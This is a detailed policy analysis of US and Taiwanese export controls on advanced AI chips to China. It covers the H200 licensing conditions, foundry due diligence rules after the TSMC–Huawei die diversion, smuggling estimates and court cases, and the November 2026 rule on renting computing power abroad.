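The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse direct shipments from there to China, so the chips have to go through the United States first. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), they would presumably be subject on entry to a 25 percent tariff that took effect on the same day as the rule. Trump had announced the 25 percent as the government's share of each sale. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a tariff on imports avoids that problem, which the 15 percent deal for the H20 had faced.

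While the chips are in the United States, a laboratory headquartered there, with no financial stake in the sale, tests a sample from every shipment. BIS said in its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications such as TPP, memory and connection speed. The tests would therefore catch little beyond a stronger chip sold as an H200.

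The remaining conditions concern the customer. The buyer can't be a military or intelligence user, or a company on the Entity List, and can't give such users remote access. Nvidia must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers, and must list any intended cloud users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to share model weights trained on the chips with anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and has openly published many of its models, from doing the same with a model it had trained on licensed H200s. It's unclear whether BIS intended this.

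These promises are hard to enforce. BIS can question Nvidia, but it can inspect a data centre in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. Yet BIS would presume that it should refuse the same chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, for its own data centre in Malaysia, where American inspectors could visit more easily.

### Taiwanese factory capacity as a test for a licence

One condition makes the licence depend on how busy TSMC is. The applicant must certify, with supporting data, that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for any of the applicant's advanced chips, taking normal waiting times into account, and that they will not divert "global foundry capacity" that would otherwise make chips of a similar or more advanced node for users in the United States.

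In 2025 the Senate backed a similar idea, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The condition on foundry capacity goes further in one respect, because it covers the use of the factory as well as the finished chips. Even if no American customer wanted Nvidia's H200s, the company could still fail the test if making them had taken wafers from products that Americans did want.

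That was likely during the 2026 shortage, because TSMC makes both the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on versions of its 5-nanometre node. If you take the condition literally, nearly every new H200 for China used capacity that could have served an American customer.

A comparison with the B300 gives a rough idea of the cost. A B300 has two dies, each about as big as the single die in an H200, so two H200s take up about as much silicon as one B300. They also need almost the same amount of high-bandwidth memory: 282 gigabytes for the pair, 288 for the B300. But the two H200s together have a TPP of about 31,700, and the B300 has about 56,000. By that measure, TSMC gets a little over half as much computing power from the same silicon when it makes H200s. (The difference is smaller in 8-bit arithmetic, because the B300's TPP comes from its 4-bit speed.)

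Nvidia could still meet the condition in several ways. It could sell chips that TSMC had already made. It could argue that the capacity would otherwise have gone to customers in Europe or the Gulf, whom the rule doesn't protect. It could also point to the allowance for normal waiting times, since a customer who always waits a year has not been delayed after eleven months. The condition doesn't mention memory and leaves open whether packaging counts as foundry capacity, although a shortage of either could delay an American order and so break the first promise.

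BIS keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't see what evidence it accepts. But it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, when the shortage was already severe, so it can't have been reading the condition very literally. The wording still lets BIS refuse a licence whenever supply is tight, without changing the rule, and if an earthquake or a blockade cut TSMC's output, Nvidia could hardly sign the certification honestly.

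The condition also applies only to chips that need this kind of licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The card is weaker and complies with the export limits. If it needs no licence, the condition does not limit how much foundry capacity Nvidia can use to make it for China.

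### How few chips arrived

The Chinese government responded to the January rule by limiting purchases. By the time BIS published it, the White House adviser David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, must approve every purchase. In mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped under the licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, an August article that draws on the Financial Times. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

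Beijing loosened its block slightly that summer. Officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should use Chinese chips where possible for inference (running finished models). ByteDance and Tencent then each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators wanted most of the rest to stay in Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware reports that the city can't supply enough electricity to run them.

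| H200s | Number | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' allowances under US licences | Up to 100,000 each, so at most about 1 million for ten companies | Financial Times, August |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Reuters, November |
| Total that Beijing might approve | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | The Information, July |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several large companies | Reuters, November |

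All four figures come from unnamed people, and the total of one million assumes that every company had the largest allowance. But they all indicate that Beijing was admitting far fewer chips than Washington had licensed. The US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the 600,000 chips there should already have met the American conditions. If they all count towards the 50 percent cap, Nvidia must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

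Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. All 600,000 would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion at the same price, so most were probably still unsold.

Chinese companies did want the chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. Some buyers got small quantities through intermediaries.

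On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The law doesn't appear to have required the halt, since Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule on remote access lists no change to the January policy.

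Beijing's restrictions would be reason enough not to send more chips to Hong Kong, but they explain less well why Nvidia gave up the smaller trade that had just brought in $2.4 billion. Politics in Washington may explain that decision. Huang, the main advocate of the sales, had resigned the week before, and Congress was investigating how restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

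Huang was chief executive again by December 3, when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that national security had been "jeopardized", and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Huang put that security at risk for profit (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's written statement announced new compliance posts and a board committee on export controls, but did not mention resuming H200 sales. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, do not expect the old arrangement to return and note that Congress is preparing more legislation.

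### A truce that left the question open

Trump's meetings with Xi in 2026 did not settle the future of chip controls. Trump visited Beijing in May, the same month Reuters reported the ten approvals, but two months later hardly any chips had shipped. The two sides seem to want different things. A licence to buy an older American chip is less useful to Beijing if it is trying to replace American chips. In 2025, Chinese negotiators reportedly asked for easier access to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips.

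The rare-earth controls and the Affiliates Rule therefore remain bargaining tools. The US government announced the rule against remote access within a week of extending its suspension of the Affiliates Rule in November 2026. Chip controls can evidently tighten as well as loosen during the truce, and Beijing could respond by delaying magnet licences.

### Should the United States sell?

Huang told the senators in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Programmers who learn Nvidia's software and build their models around it find it hard to switch. The argument is that if Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its chips, and Washington will still have a chip supply it can threaten to cut off. BIS gave a similar reason in January,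 when Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Beijing's behaviour suggests that it takes the risk of dependence seriously, which supports the argument for sales, but it also means the plan can work only as far as Beijing allows. The government admits H200s for training but reserves inference for Chinese chips. This gives China American computing power where Chinese chips are weakest and keeps a protected market for Huawei, which is close to the opposite of what supporters of sales want.

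Revenue is a weaker argument for the sales than it used to be. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, which had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. If ten companies each bought 100,000 H200s, Nvidia would take in perhaps $25 billion to $30 billion, only about a quarter of its revenue for those three months. Supporters say that Chinese sales pay for research, but Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same period, so a lack of cash clearly isn't limiting its research. The US Treasury's share of the $2.4 billion is at most $600 million.

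Opponents point to how much computing power the licences could provide. An H200 matches an H100 in peak arithmetic, so a million H200s equal a million H100-equivalents. Each has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell to China. Chinese companies could use them to train stronger models, including ones with military uses, and no screening procedure can keep the resulting knowledge inside one company. Supporters reply that the best American chips are several times stronger and that the 50 percent cap keeps the United States ahead. Both replies are correct, but a buyer with enough electricity can make up for some of the difference by using a large number of older chips.

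Huang responds to the worry about American buyers by saying that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Even if both conditions were met, American buyers could still wait longer for chips because TSMC was making H200s for China. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong used roughly as much silicon and memory as 300,000 B300s would have, and for now nobody is using them.

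The disagreement is mostly about whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, American competition would hurt it. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, an imported H200 gives China more computing power. Server prices tripled in a year, which strongly suggests that Huawei can sell all its chips, since customers don't pay that much when a good substitute is available. This could change as Chinese factories expand, and competition from Nvidia would then hurt Huawei more. For now, large H200 sales would probably help China's AI companies much more than they would hurt its chipmakers.

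## Chinese chip designs made in Taiwanese factories

A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip can design one and order it from a foundry abroad. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance all have chip-design teams, and many smaller Chinese firms only design chips. For years TSMC could legally make their AI chips without a US licence if the chips stayed below US performance limits. Some Chinese designers were still using its 7-nanometre process in November 2026, when a new US rule closed most of this route.

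BIS finds this trade harder to police than sales of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia publishes the specifications of the H200, and many customers have tested it. A new Chinese chip exists only as a set of design files when TSMC accepts the order, and TSMC relies largely on the customer to say how powerful the chip will be and who will use it. That reliance allowed what is probably the largest known breach of the chip controls.

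### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei accounted for about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC made Huawei's phone processors and also its first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, on a 7-nanometre process. That business ended when BIS cut Huawei off in 2020, and Huawei turned to SMIC.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which sells bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo wasn't on the Entity List at the time. TSMC stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, so it is still unclear how the dies got to Huawei.

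Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the figure at nearly three million. One Ascend 910B does very roughly 300 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 30 to 40 percent of what an H100 does, so two to three million dies would equal 600,000 to 1.2 million H100s. Huawei can't have got quite that much computing power from them, because packaging ruins some dies and each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. But the amount is similar to the million or so H200s that the United States later licensed for China, most of which did not arrive.

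Reuters reported in April 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and that a fine could exceed $1 billion. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine implies about $500 million worth of dies, or around $170 each if there were three million. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating. By late 2025, BIS had not announced a charge or a settlement.

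TSMC's defence is that a foundry can't see much of what happens to a chip after delivery. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Heim's argument that TSMC should not have made an AI design like this for any company based in China. The licensing threshold supports his argument, at least for the later deliveries. From November 2023, any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 needed a licence for China, and the 910B's TPP is about 5,000 to 6,400. Any dies that TSMC delivered after that date would have needed a licence even if Sophgo had kept them all.

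BIS moved faster to stop the trade than to act against TSMC. In November 2024 it sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nanometres or below. Two months later it issued the foundry due diligence rule and added Sophgo to the Entity List as one of 16 new entries, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

### The presumption and the ways around it

Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to treat any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate it. In the 2025 rule, BIS explained why this wasn't enough. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Even a foundry that did the packaging itself might have a contract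 that kept it from studying the customer's design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from that file anyway.

BIS therefore based the rule on two things that are easier to check, the process node and the number of transistors. The foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless it can show otherwise. Under the original version, a foundry went through these steps:

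1. Is it a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below? If not, the presumption doesn't apply.
2. Is the designer approved or authorised by BIS? If so, the foundry may rely on the designer's own account of the chip.
3. If not, will the foundry package the chip itself, outside China, or will an approved packaging company (OSAT) do it? If neither, the presumption stands.
4. Will the finished package contain fewer than 30 billion transistors? If so, the foundry or the OSAT can confirm this and overcome the presumption. For a package without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

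The limit in step 4 covers all the dies in the package together, so a customer can't get under it by splitting one large chip into several small ones. A chip that passes must still meet the ordinary performance limits. If the presumption stands, the foundry has to treat the chip as 3A090.a, the strongest controlled class, however weak the chip is. Whether it needs a licence then depends on the destination and the buyer, as it does for an Nvidia chip.

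The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't join it because, BIS argued, they might face "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. This concern is more about the Chinese state than about any company, so a Chinese designer can't earn approval through good conduct.

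Authorised designers are a temporary category for companies based in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States. The foundry must report to BIS every quarter on the chips it makes for them and fill in a questionnaire on each designer, with questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination or whether somebody seems to be paying too much. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, designers would originally have had to apply for approval to stay in the category after April 13, 2026, and would have dropped out 180 days after applying. In April BIS moved the date to December 31, 2026.

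The list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and specialists such as Taiwan's ASE. KYEC, which tests chips for Nvidia, was not on the list, but this matters little for Nvidia's chips because Nvidia is an approved designer.

Chinese designers could therefore use only steps 3 and 4, and the rule of November 19, 2026 took both away. Foundries and approved OSATs can no longer overcome the presumption by counting transistors if the designer is in China or another country where the strongest AI chips need a licence. ETNews (2026), a Korean trade newspaper, reports that these countries include Singapore and the four other countries that BIS added to its licence requirements in the same rule. The restriction also applies if the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by ordering through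 a subsidiary in Germany. Other designers can still use the transistor count.

### One chip before and after the change

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai has designed a chip for running trained AI models. It wants TSMC to make the chip as a single 300-square-millimetre die on a 7-nanometre process. That process fits at most about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the die can have at most about 27 billion. The chip does 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,200, about half that of Nvidia's H20.

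| Step | The start-up's chip | Before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 7 nm | Presumed controlled | Presumed controlled |
| Designer | Based in Shanghai | Neither approved nor authorised | Neither approved nor authorised |
| Packaging and transistors | ASE in Taiwan; 27 billion | Presumption overcome | Route closed |
| Real performance | TPP of 1,200 | Below every limit | Doesn't affect the presumption |
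| Result | | No licence needed | Licence needed |

High-bandwidth memory would not have changed the earlier result, because the memory condition only affected packages with 30 billion transistors or more. With a larger die of 400 square millimetres, the estimate rises to 36 billion transistors, and the chip would have needed a licence in 2026 even under the old version.

The start-up can now apply for a licence, but approval is uncertain. The easier review policy of January 2026 doesn't help, since it covers only chips already on sale in the United States. The chip's weakness should count in its favour, but BIS has less reason to approve a chip from a Chinese rival of Nvidia than one from Nvidia. The founders would face the same obstacle if they moved their headquarters to Singapore.

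The case for requiring a licence even for a chip with less than a tenth of an H100's computing power is that the transistor count was a poor test of what a die could do. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes at 7 nanometres, has a TPP of 4,992 on a die of 826 square millimetres, or about 6.0 per square millimetre. A 300-square-millimetre die with the same efficiency would have a TPP of about 1,810, which would put it in the strongest controlled class because its performance density is above 5.92. Yet it would easily pass the transistor test, so the foundry had to catch such a die by checking its performance, a check that BIS had called unreliable in 2025.

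The presumption also covers chips that have nothing to do with data centres. Xiaomi's phone processor, the XRING O1, which TSMC makes at 3 nanometres, has 19 billion transistors. Such a chip would have passed the old test, but the new rule makes no general exception for phones. BIS seems to have accepted this wider reach in exchange for more control. It says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

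Closing the route also makes the rule easier to enforce, because BIS no longer has to trust a transistor count it can't verify on its own. A House member had called on the government to enforce the due diligence requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

### What the foundries and packaging companies did

Within a day, TSMC called a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Chinese designers may generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. These processes are well over a decade old and are fine for many car and household electronics, but an AI chip made with them would be far too slow and power-hungry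 to compete with a 7-nanometre one.

TSMC's restriction on the older processes seems to go further than the presumption, which stops at 16 nanometres. TSMC has good reason to be cautious after Sophgo, because refusing an order costs it a few million dollars, while another diverted order could bring a very large fine.

Under new guidance, the company also checks a customer's place of business, parent company and main shareholders, as well as who will package the chips and how they will be shipped, The Straits Times reports. The checks apply to orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. They might have caught Sophgo if its owners or packaging company had visible links to Huawei, but a determined buyer can find a front company with no visible link to the buyer.

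TSMC has also delayed some orders from customers outside China while it checks them, according to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Nikkei Asia report. Carmakers and makers of consumer electronics still use a lot of 14- and 16-nanometre chips, so the delays may affect products that clearly aren't AI accelerators.

TSMC can afford to lose these orders. Customers in mainland China provided 7 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The same share of second-quarter sales would be about $2.8 billion, and part of that comes from older chips that TSMC can still make. Other customers are waiting for its most advanced wafers, so it should have little trouble selling much of the capacity that Chinese designers give up.

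Samsung is in a weaker position, since it has less than a tenth of TSMC's foundry revenue and needs customers more. It told Chinese clients that it was suspending some shipments until they had licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The newspaper named ByteDance and Baidu's chip business, Kunlun, as Samsung customers. The suspension doesn't cover everything Samsung makes for them, and its size is unknown. An industry source expected Washington to license ordinary phone chips, but warned that the wait could seriously disrupt production.

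Being on BIS's list had been a commercial advantage for packaging companies, because a small Chinese designer that wanted a 7-nanometre chip practically had to use a listed company or have the foundry do the packaging. Six of the 24 companies are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. ETNews reports concern in South Korea that they will now lose work from designers in China and South-East Asia. They can still package chips for those designers if BIS grants a licence, but using them no longer removes the need for one.

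### Taiwan's own export law

All the restrictions so far come from Washington. Taiwan has its own export controls, but as of June 2026 it did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. Officials could warn a seller that a shipment might break American rules, but they could prosecute only if they found a violation of another Taiwanese law.

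They did so for the first time in May 2026, when they detained several suspected chip smugglers on charges of falsifying documents. This charge is harder to prove than an illegal export would be, because prosecutors have to find a false statement in the paperwork. Taiwan is much stricter about chip technology than about finished chips. A month before the detentions, a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data.

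The main exception is that Taiwanese firms need their government's permission to do business with Huawei or SMIC, which Taiwan blacklisted in June 2025. This adds little to TSMC's obligations, since US law already barred it from supplying Huawei. The blacklist also doesn't restrict business with a company like Sophgo unless officials can link it to a listed company.

In June 2026, Taiwan's government planned to control AI chip sales to all customers in China, probably above a performance threshold like the American one. Prosecutors could then treat smuggling as a criminal export violation. The plan was part of trade talks with the United States. Taiwan had agreed in general terms to follow the American approach but had not decided how closely to copy the US rules, and senior officials on both sides still had to approve the details.

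Such a law would matter most for companies that resell or assemble servers. BIS can pressure TSMC by threatening its supply of American equipment, but a small trading company in Taipei may have no American suppliers it needs to keep. A Taiwanese threshold would also make TSMC's compliance less dependent on Washington. If a US president relaxed the chip controls as part of a deal with Beijing, TSMC might still need Taipei's permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer.

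Taiwan's leaders have been wary of using chips this way. In 2025 the government restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's unofficial embassy there, but withdrew the measure two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan didn't want to turn semiconductors into a weapon, though it would respond if others harmed its interests. The official statement on the May detentions was also cautious. According to the Taipei Times, it didn't mention Japan, through which the servers had allegedly passed, or the authorities' suspicion that one batch had already reached Hong Kong.

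### Beijing's response

The Chinese government treats Taiwan's controls as obedience to Washington. When Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused its ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States. A month later, in July 2025, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to eight Taiwanese companies and organisations. The 2026 plan drew similar criticism in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party. In *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies predicted that a ban would have "catastrophic consequences" for Taiwan's chip industry without holding back China's.

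The first half of that prediction is hard to believe for TSMC, which should have little trouble replacing its mainland customers. Taiwan's server assemblers may have more to lose. Global Times also cites Taiwanese media that expect higher compliance costs and some lost business, a more modest and plausible claim.

Chinese regulators were also considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having foreign foundries, including TSMC, make their advanced chips, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in September 2026, citing the Financial Times. The ban would change nothing for Huawei, which had lost legal access to TSMC six years earlier, but Alibaba and ByteDance would have to give up better factories than any in China.

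The likely motive is to guarantee customers for Chinese foundries, much as Beijing's limits on H200 purchases protect Chinese chip designers. Security may be another reason, because companies that use TSMC must share their designs with a manufacturer that answers to American regulators. The US rule has since achieved most of the proposal's aim, without Beijing facing complaints from its own technology companies. Companies that can't get a licence will have to redesign their chips for production at SMIC, where Huawei is already a major customer.

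## Smuggled chips and rented computing power in third countries

A Chinese company can gain the use of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre in three ways. Someone can ship them to China without a licence, which is smuggling under US law. The company's Malaysian subsidiary can buy them, but the sale needs a licence, which BIS refuses by default. Or a local owner can rent them to the company over the internet. US export rules generally allowed such renting until November 19, 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

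### Estimating the smuggled total

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately from supply-chain leaks and from sales in China. For the first estimate, it added up the chips alleged to have been smuggled in indictments and press investigations, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists have been able to count these dealers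 because selling the chips isn't a crime in China, so dealers advertise fairly openly. Epoch AI then ran many simulations with random values for each uncertain input.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| From diversion | Investigators and journalists detect 10–80% of smuggling, median 25% | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From resale | 38–150 dealers in 2024, mostly selling 204–12,000 chips a year each | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
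| Combined | Weighted average | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The detection rate matters most, but it is largely a guess influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unresolved cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 alleged H100-equivalents. If Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips, the total would fall by about 40 percent.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria also started from the CNAS figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

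In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, Juniewicz uses customs records as a separate check. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers would create such a gap if they misdescribed servers leaving Malaysia but had less reason to do so when the servers arrived in China. At the prices in Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents.

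Trade records can also differ for innocent reasons. One country may record where a product was made while the other records where it was last shipped from, and goods passing through free-trade zones often cause confusion. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. The gap makes smuggling on a scale of billions of dollars more believable, but it doesn't show how many chips got through.

Malaysian customs officers have found shipments that fit this pattern. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million) and declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components, as Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*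 (2026) reports. Together the two seizures are worth less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade records.

### The court cases

The largest criminal case so far concerns Supermicro, the American server maker. US prosecutors charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which they allege had most of the servers sent on to China through brokers. The prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Because the total that reached China is uncertain, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion was diverted there. BIS had blocked Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, so there may well be other cases that aren't public yet.

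A much smaller case, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, has gone further, and the Texas company Hao Global has reached a plea deal. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in all four federal cases it covers.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang used to say that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing in part that a complete system weighs nearly two tons and is easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him, according to Quartz. The weight of a full rack is weak evidence against smuggling, since the chips also come in much smaller servers.

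### Subsidiaries and companies with unclear owners

The headquarters test used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023. It is simple to apply to a subsidiary that carries its parent's name, but much harder to apply to a private company in Singapore owned by other private companies. A firm with Chinese investors but no Chinese parent can pass the test. BIS's November 2026 rule requires data centres and chip exporters to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China, but they can only check the ownership records they can get.

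The headquarters test also gives Chinese companies a reason not to own chips abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. If the report is accurate, the engineers' company got the computing power it needed without bringing any chips into China.

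### Why export law didn't cover renting

Export controls apply when someone sends a controlled product, program or technical information to another country or person. A company that rents an AI chip gets none of these. It sends in data and gets back a trained model or answers to its questions. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

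The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is even less certain than the amount they smuggle. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies know how much they rent to Chinese customers but don't publish it.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The Senate has its own version, but in November the administration went ahead without a new law.

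### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The new rule controls the chips a data centre uses rather than controlling the rental contract directly. A supplier needs a licence to export a controlled AI chip, or to pass it on abroad, if it knows the chip will go into a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS decides applications case by case, which is softer than the presumption of refusal for selling the same chips to a Chinese subsidiary.

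BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP, the sum of the total processing performance of the chips involved. You can convert it into a number of chips by dividing:

number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

| Chip | TPP | Most chips that stay within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| Nvidia B300 (strongest Blackwell) | about 56,000 | about 214 |

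Three full racks of 72 B300s would therefore exceed the limit. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let most countries import 790 million TPP over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The new threshold is about 1.5 percent of that.

The limit is stricter for Blackwell chips than it appears from the TPP figures, because developers use the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic mostly to run trained models. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is used to calculate H100-equivalents, 214 B300s match only about 500 H100s.

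Within the limit, a company could train a 2024 model like DeepSeek's V3, though slowly. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or a little under two months. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H800, so 757 H200s would need about five months. The strongest models of 2026 need far more computing power.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several buildings, because it also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company could apparently stay within the limit, though, by renting 700 H200s from each of five unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could easily run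 finished models for its users.

The rule also covers chips that the owner bought for another purpose. If a data centre in Frankfurt bought 2,000 H200s for German customers and later rented half of them to Alibaba, the operator would need a licence, because BIS treats the change in use as a new transfer.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that plan to buy Nvidia's next chips, but much less so to those that only want to use their current chips until they wear out.

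BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips abroad to run TikTok's video feed. But the same chips could train a language model, and an operator would have to know a good deal about its customer's work to notice.

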